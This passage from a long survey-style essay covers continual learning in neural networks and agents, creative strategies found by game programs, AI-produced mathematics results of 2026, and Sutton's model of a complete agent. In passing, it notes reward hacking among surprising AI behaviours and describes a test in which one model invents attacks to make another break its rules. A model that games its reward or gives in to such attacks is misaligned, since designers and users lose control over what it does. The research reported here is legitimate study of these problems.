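The algorithm rarely resets units. In the CIFAR-100 test it reset one in 100,000 units per update, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity entirely in that test. On the ImageNet tasks the algorithm beat every alternative, and the ant with changing friction kept adapting with little or no decline.

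The paper's abstract goes further than these results in claiming that only algorithms that keep injecting variety maintain plasticity indefinitely. Networks trained with L2 regularisation, a much simpler method that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, kept improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. But L2 regularisation was not always enough. The CIFAR-100 network already used it and still declined, and in the ant with constant friction it made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to a good way of walking. Continual backpropagation was also very sensitive to its settings in the ant tests unless the researchers added a little L2 regularisation, so the evidence best supports using both.

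None of these tests measured forgetting. Resetting only the least useful units limits the damage to old skills, but ordinary training still overwrites them.

### What later studies found

Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports one on smaller models of the same type, with 5 million to 314 million weights. The models learned eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens (word fragments) at a time, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't in the cycle, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

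At first, practice in other languages made most of the models quicker at Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower. The smallest declined right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a curve to the point where the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

P is the number of weights, excluding the table that represents the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by about 77%. A model with a billion weights should begin to decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier finding by other researchers that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

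Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making a model larger delays the problem but can't remove it. Still, the decline may well begin too late to matter in ordinary training of the largest models. By their curve, a model with a trillion weights would begin to decline after over 500 trillion tokens, more than 80 times the text in the 167-language collection they drew on. This is weak evidence, because they fitted the curve to models below 314 million weights, about 3,000 times smaller. The effect was also small enough that differences between the languages often hid it.

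The cause is still unclear. In some of the language models, one layer went almost entirely dormant, but a 12-million-weight model kept getting worse even after its share of dormant units stopped rising.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, dispute how much the standard experiments prove, because the tasks in them change abruptly. Real change is often slower, as when the word "sick" gained the meaning "cool" while people went on using it for illness. In one of their tests, a small network memorised random labels for images of digits, with new labels for each task. Accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks when the labels changed all at once, but stayed nearly perfect when they changed in 50 small steps.

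This is good evidence that sudden changes often make the problem look worse than it is. But the problem can also occur without them. The ant failed on a floor that never changed, and the three smallest language models declined even when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages evenly from the start.

The evidence is even more mixed for reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but could help preserve it in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because of instability in their value estimates, which they build from their own later estimates, rather than because of plasticity loss.

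The advice to keep weights small has held up better. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay during pretraining, which pulls weights harder towards zero, makes language models gain more from later training, even when it makes them worse at the end of pretraining. BBF already uses weight decay on Atari.

### Problems that no fixed policy solves

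The ability to keep learning is useful only if there is something left to learn. In 2023 David Abel and colleagues proposed a definition based on this idea. As Behdin and colleagues summarise it, a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. An agent has a set of policies and a learning rule that picks one of them based on everything that has happened so far. It stops learning when the rule picks the same policy from then on.

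Suppose the two-lever machine from the last section now switches which lever pays after every 100 pulls, without any signal. The agent has only two policies, "always left" and "always right", and each averages 50 points per 100 pulls. A learning rule that changes policy whenever a pull fails loses one pull after each switch and earns 99. This rule never settles on one policy, so the problem is continual.

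If the agent is given one more policy, "repeat the last lever if it gave a reward, otherwise switch", it can follow that policy forever and also earn 99. The machine hasn't changed, but the problem is no longer continual, because the agent now switches levers by remembering the last result instead of by changing its policy. Whether a problem requires endless learning therefore depends on which policies the agent can represent.

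Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in 2024 that an agent's policies will never be enough for real problems, because the world is always far richer than any agent inside it can represent. Under this "big world hypothesis", the world will seem to the agent to keep changing even if it follows fixed laws. A walker who can remember only one number for the steepness of the ground should keep updating it along the way, because the average for the whole country doesn't show how steep a particular hill is. Sutton, who also worked on the plasticity study, takes the same view in the OaK design for a complete agent.

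In Atari games, by contrast, the agent is much bigger than its world, and a fixed policy can in principle be perfect. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that the benchmark needs only 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes for a game, while a DQN has over 1.7 million weights.

Behdin and colleagues accept that the hypothesis does not apply to a checkers program that has solved the game, since it has nothing left to learn. The hypothesis also rules out only a perfect fixed policy, so a fixed policy might still be good enough for years. How much an agent gains by continuing to learn depends on how fast its situation changes and how fast it can learn.

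### Judging and using agents that keep learning

Researchers normally train an agent, freeze it and report its average score. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object that this assumes an end to learning, as well as a world that can restart. A continual learner never gets the same situation twice, so nobody can average its results over repeated attempts. They propose to judge an agent by its regret in the situations it actually meets:

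$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(G_t^{\phi} - G_t\right)$$

G is the discounted reward the agent can expect from step t onwards. G^φ is what it could expect if it changed its policy from then on in a particular way, φ. The average difference between the two should fall to zero for every change on a chosen list, in any environment.

An agent that always pulls the left lever on a machine where only the right one pays can expect 0. With γ = 0.9, switching to the right lever would bring 10, so its regret is 10 at every step and it clearly needs to learn. On the machine that swaps the paying lever every 100 pulls, however, the same agent has no regret on average, because always pulling right would have earned just as little. How strict the measure is therefore depends on which changes to the agent's behavior it considers. Bowling and Elelimy also concede that the measure can't rank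 two agents, since each agent's choices lead it into different situations.

Behdin and colleagues argue that if a system still receives a reliable reward after release, and its world is too big to master beforehand, its developers waste information when they stop training it. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the model from accepted and rejected suggestions every hour and a half to two hours. It now shows 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate.

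In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers with passengers using a reinforcement learning system that keeps learning while in use. Each match changes where a driver ends up, which affects later matches. Lyft credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Its engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested it by alternating it with the old system in live use before a full release.

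These cases show that learning from live use can help, though neither figure isolates the benefit of learning continually. Cursor's cycle could also be seen as very frequent ordinary retraining. Behdin and colleagues answer that people decide when and how to update a system in ordinary retraining, whereas a true continual learner decides for itself. However, engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, while one that updates itself may change after the tests. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes from the conditions it was trained on. They accept that their argument fails where the reward is missing or unreliable, as it would be for a robot vacuum cleaner in someone's home.

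### Artificial change and the need for memory

Tang and colleagues also criticize research on continual reinforcement learning more broadly. Most experiments add a hidden change to a simple task in which the agent otherwise sees everything it needs, such as the ant on a changing floor. Such tests measure whether a network can relearn after the change, but an agent in a big world also has to cope with seeing only a small part of what is going on.

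Their alternative, Forager, is a grid where the agent collects mushrooms and sees only the squares near it. One version has two patches with the same two colours of mushroom. In the top patch, the agent gains 4 points for a purple mushroom and loses 2 for an orange one. In the bottom patch, it loses at least 8 points for any mushroom. Every 250,000 steps, the patches swap places and the colour that earns points changes.

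PPO got steadily worse, as it had with the ant, but DQN declined only slightly. Several remedies for plasticity loss helped PPO, and one that pulls the weights towards their starting values eliminated its decline. Even then, PPO scored far below a search program that could see the whole grid.

Memory helped much more. A version of PPO with a network that carries information from one step to the next lost no plasticity and scored almost as well as the search program. But when the researchers froze its weights halfway through, its score dropped considerably, so it was still relearning as well as using its memory.

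Forager is artificial too, as its designers say, and its rewards also change on a hidden schedule. In a harder version, the agent itself causes change, because a species dies out after the agent has eaten 10,000 of it and a new species replaces it. Every version of PPO stopped improving early and stayed well below the search programs.

### How pretrained agents improve after release

A pretrained agent starts with far more knowledge than PPO in a mushroom field, and its developers have more ways to let it improve. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts them into one formula:

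$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

θ stands for the model's weights and s for everything the harness stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. U is whatever method turns new experience e into changes to either one.

The most common approach leaves θ alone and changes s. The agent writes down what it learned from a task and looks up relevant notes before the next one. *Continual Learning Exam* tests agents that work this way on 120 chains of five professional assignments. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later ones draw on details from earlier ones, such as a client's preferences. The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the chains. Feedback and a second try after a failure added a median of 5.3 percentage points. These scores mix skill at the work with learning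 from it. *Continual Learning Bench* tries to separate the two by measuring how much an agent gains from experience. It found that agents often read too much into what they had just seen.

An agent can also adjust its choices directly, without changing its weights. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that stores past attempts, finds those that resemble the current situation, and estimates how much better or worse than usual each action turned out. It then adds these estimates to the scores the model uses to pick its next output. If two actions have equal scores, adding 1 to one of them raises its chance of being picked from 50% to 73%.

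Developers can instead update the weights from live use, as Cursor does. Many training methods need several attempts at the same situation, but a live agent gets only one. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) works around this by storing each attempt and reusing it for up to 50 updates. In its test, one model had to obey a set of rules while another kept inventing new ways to make it break them. The defending model resisted in 27.2% of cases without any adaptation, 24.1% with examples from earlier attacks in its prompt, and 75.2% with the best kind of weight update. The updated model also forgot about half as much. The test used only 100 attack scenarios.

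### An experiment with eight methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives a wider comparison. Its researchers put eight methods through the same sequences of tasks, mostly with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model with 8 billion weights. Three of the methods matter most here:

- GEPA leaves the weights alone and keeps rewriting the model's instructions in the light of its mistakes.
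- SDFT trains the weights on examples, but also pulls the model towards its own earlier answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) puts the cost of this method at about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that beat the group's average.

| What changed | What worked best | What went wrong |
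|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks, one after another | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on a finance task and lost nearly all of it during the next one |
| Facts on Wikipedia, over four monthly snapshots | GRPO learned new facts without losing old ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Company reports from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | SDFT reached about 62% on later years, where guessing gives 50% | GEPA and GRPO got worse on later years |

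GEPA learned the most new Wikipedia facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, so notes can crowd out old knowledge too. SDFT's pull towards its earlier answers protected its skills in the first test but made it harder to replace answers that were out of date.

In a fourth test, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40%. Both models' success rates were close to zero on ten-step chains.

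The researchers conclude that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. That seems right for this model, but the experiment was small, with 500 training examples for each of the three unrelated tasks. The model also ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the comparison leaves out the kind of direct adjustment that *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes. GRPO's success with new facts would be hard to repeat in live use, because GRPO needs several tries at each question.

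### Whether long memory is enough

The argument for fixed weights and a long memory starts from the lever machine, where the fixed policy "repeat what paid, otherwise switch" does as well as endless relearning while remembering only one pull. A pretrained model with a long record of its own experience is a far more capable version of that policy. Its developers can read, correct and delete its notes, which they can't easily do with weights. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) calls external memory an "appealing shortcut" because it seems to avoid the choice between stability and plasticity. An essay titled *implications of continual learning for llm agents* counts learning within a very long context as continual learning, though a weaker form than lasting changes to the weights.

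The main argument against relying on stored records for continued learning is that an agent's weights determine what it can do with them. No record of chess games, however long, would have taught AdA to play chess. Some skills are also hard to put into notes. A client's preferences can fit in a sentence, but a page of advice on returning a fast serve does not make anyone good at it. Any record also eventually grows too long for the model to take in at once, so the agent has to choose what to look up, and it may choose badly.

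Most of the experiments above favour weight updates, but both direct comparisons used an 8-billion-weight model. Models that small are poor at writing useful notes and following long ones. GPT-6 Astra did almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with its weights fixed, so stronger models may get much more out of memory than these tests suggest. A fair test would run one strong model through months of varied work twice, once with notes only and once with weight updates as well.

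Good notes are probably enough for facts, preferences and procedures. They are less likely to be enough when a job needs an ability the model doesn't have, and then somebody has to train the model. Another paper titled *Position*, on modular memory, proposes using memory for quick adaptation and weight updates for slow, stable improvement. Companies already do a crude version of this when they release an agent that keeps notes and replace its model a few months later.

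## Creativity: inventing strategies and ideas

An agent could keep learning for years and still end up knowing only what people already know. The philosopher Margaret Boden set out what going further would involve in *The Creative Mind* (1990). For Boden, an idea is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, whether it is new to everyone or only to whoever has it. Boden also describes three routes to a new idea:

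- Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in comparing an atom to a solar system.
- Exploration searches a structured space of possibilities, such as the positions that can arise in chess, and finds something there that nobody had noticed.
- Transformation changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before. In the nineteenth century, geometers dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found consistent geometries without it.

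Game-playing programs explore, and a small calculation shows how they do it.

### How search finds an unlikely move

At every position s on each of its 800 lines of play, AlphaZero's search has to pick a move a to follow next. It picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result of the lines searched through the move, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, or 0 if the move is untried. P is the move's prior, the probability that the network gave it before any searching. N(s) is the number of lines searched from the position so far, N(s, a) is the number that took the move, and c is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for moves that have been searched relatively little. It is larger for moves with a high prior, falls as the move is searched more, and grows slowly while the search tries other moves.

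Suppose a position has two legal moves. The obvious one has a prior of 99%, and lines through it average 0.10. The odd one has a prior of 1%, but it is the better move, and any line through it returns 0.30. AlphaZero sends each new line through the move with the higher total. After 100 lines, all through the obvious move, that move's total is 0.22 and the odd move's is 0.125. After 217 lines, the odd move is just ahead, at 0.1841 against 0.1836. The next line goes through it and returns 0.30, which raises its total to 0.39, and every remaining line follows it. The odd move finishes with 583 visits to the obvious move's 217, so AlphaZero plays it.

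Training then raises the network's prior for that move from 1% towards 583/800, or 73%, so the next search of a similar position gives it more weight from the start.

The method can also miss good moves. If the odd move's strength showed only much later in the game, its first line might return −0.10, and the search would not try the move again within the 800 lines. The exploration noise in AlphaZero's self-play reduces this problem by occasionally causing the search to examine a neglected move more thoroughly.

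### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, recalls that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes his account and one from Marc Lanctot, who was watching in DeepMind's London office. The colleague narrating the match there stopped short, and people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out the plan behind the move. The stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that helped AlphaGo win the game.

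Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and its priors came from a network trained to predict human moves. DeepMind told Wired in 2016 that this network had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, so P in the formula was tiny. Self-play raised Q, because AlphaGo's estimate of who was winning came largely from games it had played against itself.

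AlphaGo's 2016 paper gives its constant c as 5. With that value, and everything else as in the two-move example, the search first tries a move with a prior of one in 10,000 after about 58,000 lines. A search of 800 lines would never reach it.

Lee's best-known move of the match, the 78th of the fourth game, also had a one-in-10,000 chance of being played, by DeepMind's estimate. AlphaGo answered it badly, probably because its search had barely explored a move with so low a prior probability, and lost its only game of the five.

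### Other inventions by game programs

Move 37 doesn't show how much AlphaGo depended on the human games it trained on. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and used no human games. Over 40 days of self-play, it worked out the joseki, the corner sequences that Go players have refined over many centuries, and then replaced some of them with its own. Silver says top players now study these new sequences and use them in competition. He describes self-play as millions of tiny discoveries, in which the system keeps what works and builds on it.

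Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including 16 newly reported by the researchers involved. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, is one of the clearest cases. Human players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200, a kind of bet experts associated with bad players.

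A simplified hand shows why this can work. Suppose the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the opponent holds something in between. If the bettor puts B into a pot of P, the opponent has to risk B to win P + B, so calling makes money only if more than B/(P + 2B) of the bets are bluffs. That limit is a third for a $100 bet into a $100 pot, and almost a half for a $10,000 bet. A huge bet therefore lets the bettor take the pot with more worthless hands. The strategy fails badly if the opponent can hold the best hand, and Noam Brown, who led the team, stresses that it needs the right situations and the right balance of hands.

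Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk, used some unusual strategies. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built fleets. This left its border with France nearly open, but most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. In one game as England, it gave up its entire homeland, retook it later and finished in a very strong position.

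Reinforcement learning systems have invented some strategies that people already knew. In 2022, a reinforcement learning method called M-FOS learned to play a repeated game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. It arrived at extortion, a strategy which ensures that any gain the opponent makes brings the extorter several times as much. Game theorists had described extortion only ten years earlier, and M-FOS found it without using their work.

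Dharna and colleagues were looking for surprises, so their collection doesn't show how common these cases are. It also includes many cases of reward hacking, where the system earns reward in a way its designers didn't want.

### What people learned from the programs

If a machine's new ideas are good, people should be able to use them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested this for Go in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). For more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after the move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human play improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves not seen in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

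Players must have copied some of these moves from programs, so part of the rise in novelty came from the machines. The rise in quality is harder to dismiss. The program that judged the moves might have favoured its own style, but it was also far stronger than any of the players.

In a more direct experiment, described in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for patterns of activity that separated the lines it preferred from the lines it rejected. They discarded any pattern that also explained human games well, and any that a weaker copy of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples. They illustrated each remaining pattern with a set of positions.

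Four top grandmasters tried to find the best move in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions built on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may be ordinary practice. The evidence is still unusual because the researchers had selected the ideas for being absent from human play.

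People don't always adopt strategies that work. Since playing Diplodocus, the expert Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra gives up home territory more readily, but still won't use its opening for Germany. Zijlstra suspects that the opening would improve most experienced players' average result, but hates the idea of throwing away a game that was going well. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to a general difference between reinforcement learning, which maximises the average result, and people, who often guard against the worst case. Some strategies may have looked new only because people had found them too uncomfortable to try.

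### The limits of a fixed game

AlphaGo's move 37 did not change the rules, board or aim of Go. On this view, game programs only explore possibilities within a fixed game. No amount of self-play would lead AlphaZero to generate the idea that Go would be more interesting with a different rule.

The strength of this objection depends on what "space" means. Boden means the habits and conventions of a way of thinking, which are much narrower than the set of legal moves. Human players had a rule about shoulder hits, and giving it up opened moves they would previously have ruled out. This changed their space, even though AlphaGo had only explored a larger one. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule to give up because nobody had taught it one.

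The objection holds for rules and goals. In 2020, DeepMind researchers and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik tested nine chess variants, including one without castling, to see which would produce livelier games. AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch, but people devised the rule changes and decided which results were attractive.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a better test. A proof has to follow fixed rules of logic, but mathematicians also transform their subject by inventing new definitions and kinds of object. AI also produced its most striking new results of 2026 in mathematics.

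In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. In September its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude.

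Many of the October results look like combination, though of a very strong kind. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with a colleague, and someone else had extended it in a second paper. The trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart.

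The most celebrated paper of the release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge of the strip, which gets thinner further up. OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros beyond 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full hypothesis.

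According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as using a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers by filtering out unwanted ones) to make two existing methods compatible. This is also mostly a combination of existing ideas, but the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

Other results came from avoiding the usual approach. In 1970, mathematicians showed that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open because mathematicians expected to answer it with a particular type of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* quotes the computer scientist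 Amnon Shashua on a proof by Claude that separates two classes of computation. Shashua says that the tools Claude chose would never have occurred to a human mathematician, and calls the moment mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo Zero. Shashua knows the subject but also runs an AI start-up, so some enthusiasm is to be expected.

It is too early to say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new concept or is a very large combination of old ones, because mathematicians do not yet understand it well enough. It first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof a day later. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*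 adds that others cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that leading mathematicians were beginning to understand it.

### Proofs and counterexamples

Sceptics explained the early successes more simply, by saying that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample can be enough to refute a conjecture, and a computer can try a great many candidates and check each one. That would make mathematics much like an Atari game. Zucker's *You Should Do a Breakthrough* describes a computer science graduate who gave ChatGPT a link to a list of conjectures in graph theory, told it to pick one and refute it, and went for a nap. ChatGPT refuted a conjecture that had been open for about 22 years. Zucker calls concrete, easily verified counterexamples like this a rather specific kind of breakthrough.

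The explanation does not fit the later results. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 problems, or 21%, ended in a counterexample. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

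Counterexamples can also contain reusable ideas. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique behind the unit-distance result within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture.

### How much reward alone can do

All of these systems had learned from human writing before any reinforcement learning. Their training data included Sauer's papers, or papers like them, which gave them existing ideas to combine. An agent that starts from random weights has no such ideas and would first have to invent the relevant branches of mathematics. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence about pretrained models trained further by reward, but little evidence about reward on its own.

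Some evidence on whether reinforcement learning systems can invent ideas comes from mathematics. In 2021, Adam Zsolt Wagner used a small agent with random initial weights to attack conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. One conjecture held that two measurements of a connected graph with n points always add up to at least √(n − 1) + 1. The agent built graphs one line at a time, received more reward for smaller sums, and produced a 19-point graph that disproves the conjecture. A year later, AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, treated fast matrix multiplication as a game in which each move uses one multiplication. In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers in 47 multiplications, where the best known method had taken 49.

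Nobody had found either result before, and both agents succeeded because a person had turned a question into a game with a running score. Proofs rarely come with such a score. Half a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would earn nothing, so an agent working on it would face the same problem as one learning Freeway, where the chicken scores only after crossing the whole road. From-scratch reinforcement learning is therefore best suited to the kind of mathematics that sceptics thought was all AI could do.

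### Choosing a worthwhile problem

People also chose the questions. Zvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt telling it to resolve them even if they were open, and it solved about 9%. Mathematicians had posed those problems because they thought them worth asking, often after years of work. Working from an existing list also takes judgement. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems left by Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

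Some mathematicians fear that new conjectures will run out, because they tend to arise while people are struggling with old ones. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, Quanta's maths editor, as saying that AI models "just skip to the end". After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 of their colleagues have signed the letter.

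So far there is more evidence that AI can invent useful techniques than that it can come up with good questions. People have reused the unit-distance method, and four other papers in OpenAI's own release cite its result on the zeta function. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the 372 papers could do all sorts of things with them. But the AI systems were answering questions rather than posing them, and dynomight, a blogger who does mathematics, lists thinking up theorems as a separate step of the work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that the gain from AI is only about 50%, because it does some steps in minutes and is still bad at others.

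Machines have posed problems before. The list in Zucker's example came from Graffiti.pc, a program by Ermelinda DeLaViña that followed an earlier one from the 1980s. Such a program stores a set of graphs and proposes inequalities between their properties. It keeps an inequality only if it holds for every stored graph and, for at least one graph, gives a tighter bound than every earlier inequality. Mathematicians have written papers on these inequalities.

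Minimo, a 2024 system by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, learns to pose mathematical problems as well as solve them. It starts with random weights and the axioms of a small area such as arithmetic. It then makes up conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains itself to generate ones that are provable but hard for it. This training also made it better at proving textbook theorems it had not trained on. A reinforcement learning agent that starts from scratch can therefore, in principle, choose its own problems. But Minimo's designers supplied the criterion for choosing them, and many pointless sums also meet it.

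ARC-AGI-4, which the ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, targets what its organisers call the invention gap. Faisal reports that its tasks should require new ideas, not just known ones. The organisers think the 2026 results show that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

If a test like this uses tasks with fixed solutions, its designers already know the ideas needed to solve them. The test can then show that an idea was new to the machine, but not that nobody had thought of it before. The designers could avoid this by scoring the result, as Wagner did with graphs, and leaving the method open, but in both cases they would still be choosing the problem.

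A test of whether a system can choose good questions would have to let it pose its own and then check whether they mattered. Mathematicians judge a question partly by its consequences. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis almost in passing in 1859, and it became famous because so many other theorems turned out to depend on it. Researchers could train a model only on papers written before 2000, have it propose questions, and count how many of those questions mathematicians later took up or found useful. They could then compare the result with the same count for questions people were asking at the time. This method would favour questions close to existing work and could easily miss one that transformed the subject.

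## The parts of a complete agent

People set their own goals all day, and posing a good question is an ambitious form of this. For example, someone who gets off a train in an unfamiliar city, hungry and with a meeting in three hours, has to decide what to do first.

A traveller in a new city uses perception to pick out the few things that matter on a noisy street, such as a crossing or a menu in a window. Memory stores the route back to the station. A world model, built up over years in other cities, predicts that a street full of offices will have somewhere to eat. Planning runs at several time scales at once, from the next step off the kerb to the rest of the afternoon. Curiosity leads the traveller to a market hall that wasn't on the way. The traveller also sets subgoals, such as finding a cash machine, and drops them when they are no longer needed.

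Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks several sciences already share a rough picture of such an agent. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, finds the same four parts under different names in psychology, neuroscience, economics, control theory and AI:

- Perception condenses everything the agent has seen and done into a summary of its present situation. For an Atari agent, this may be just the last four frames and the last action.
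- The reactive policy quickly turns that summary into an action.
- The value function estimates how much reward will follow.
- The transition model predicts what each possible action would lead to. Trying out actions in this model without taking them is planning.

Sutton notes that few agents have all four parts in a developed form. His model has no explicit place for curiosity or exploration. He considers the subtasks that an agent sets itself underrated, but he leaves them out because the other fields don't yet agree on them. He also excludes anything specific to our world, such as objects, three-dimensional space and language. Chollet and Lake count some of these among the foundations of human intelligence.

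### What the designers supplied

| Part | AlphaZero | DQN on Atari | Pretrained agent with tools | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | supplied board encoding, learned features | supplied shrinking and stacking of frames, learned features | learned from human text and images | evolved senses, refined by learning |
| Memory | supplied: the last eight positions | supplied: the last four frames | supplied by the harness, with learned skill in using it | evolved, with learned habits |
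| World model | supplied: the exact rules | none | learned, mostly from human data | learned, starting from early expectations |
| Planning | supplied search, learned judgement | none | learned, as written reasoning | evolved capacity, learned methods |
| Curiosity | supplied random noise | supplied random moves | partly learned, partly prompted | inborn, shaped by learning |
| Subgoals | none | none | learned, within a task that someone sets | set by the person |
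| Overall goal | supplied: win | supplied: score | supplied: the user's request | inborn drives and chosen aims |

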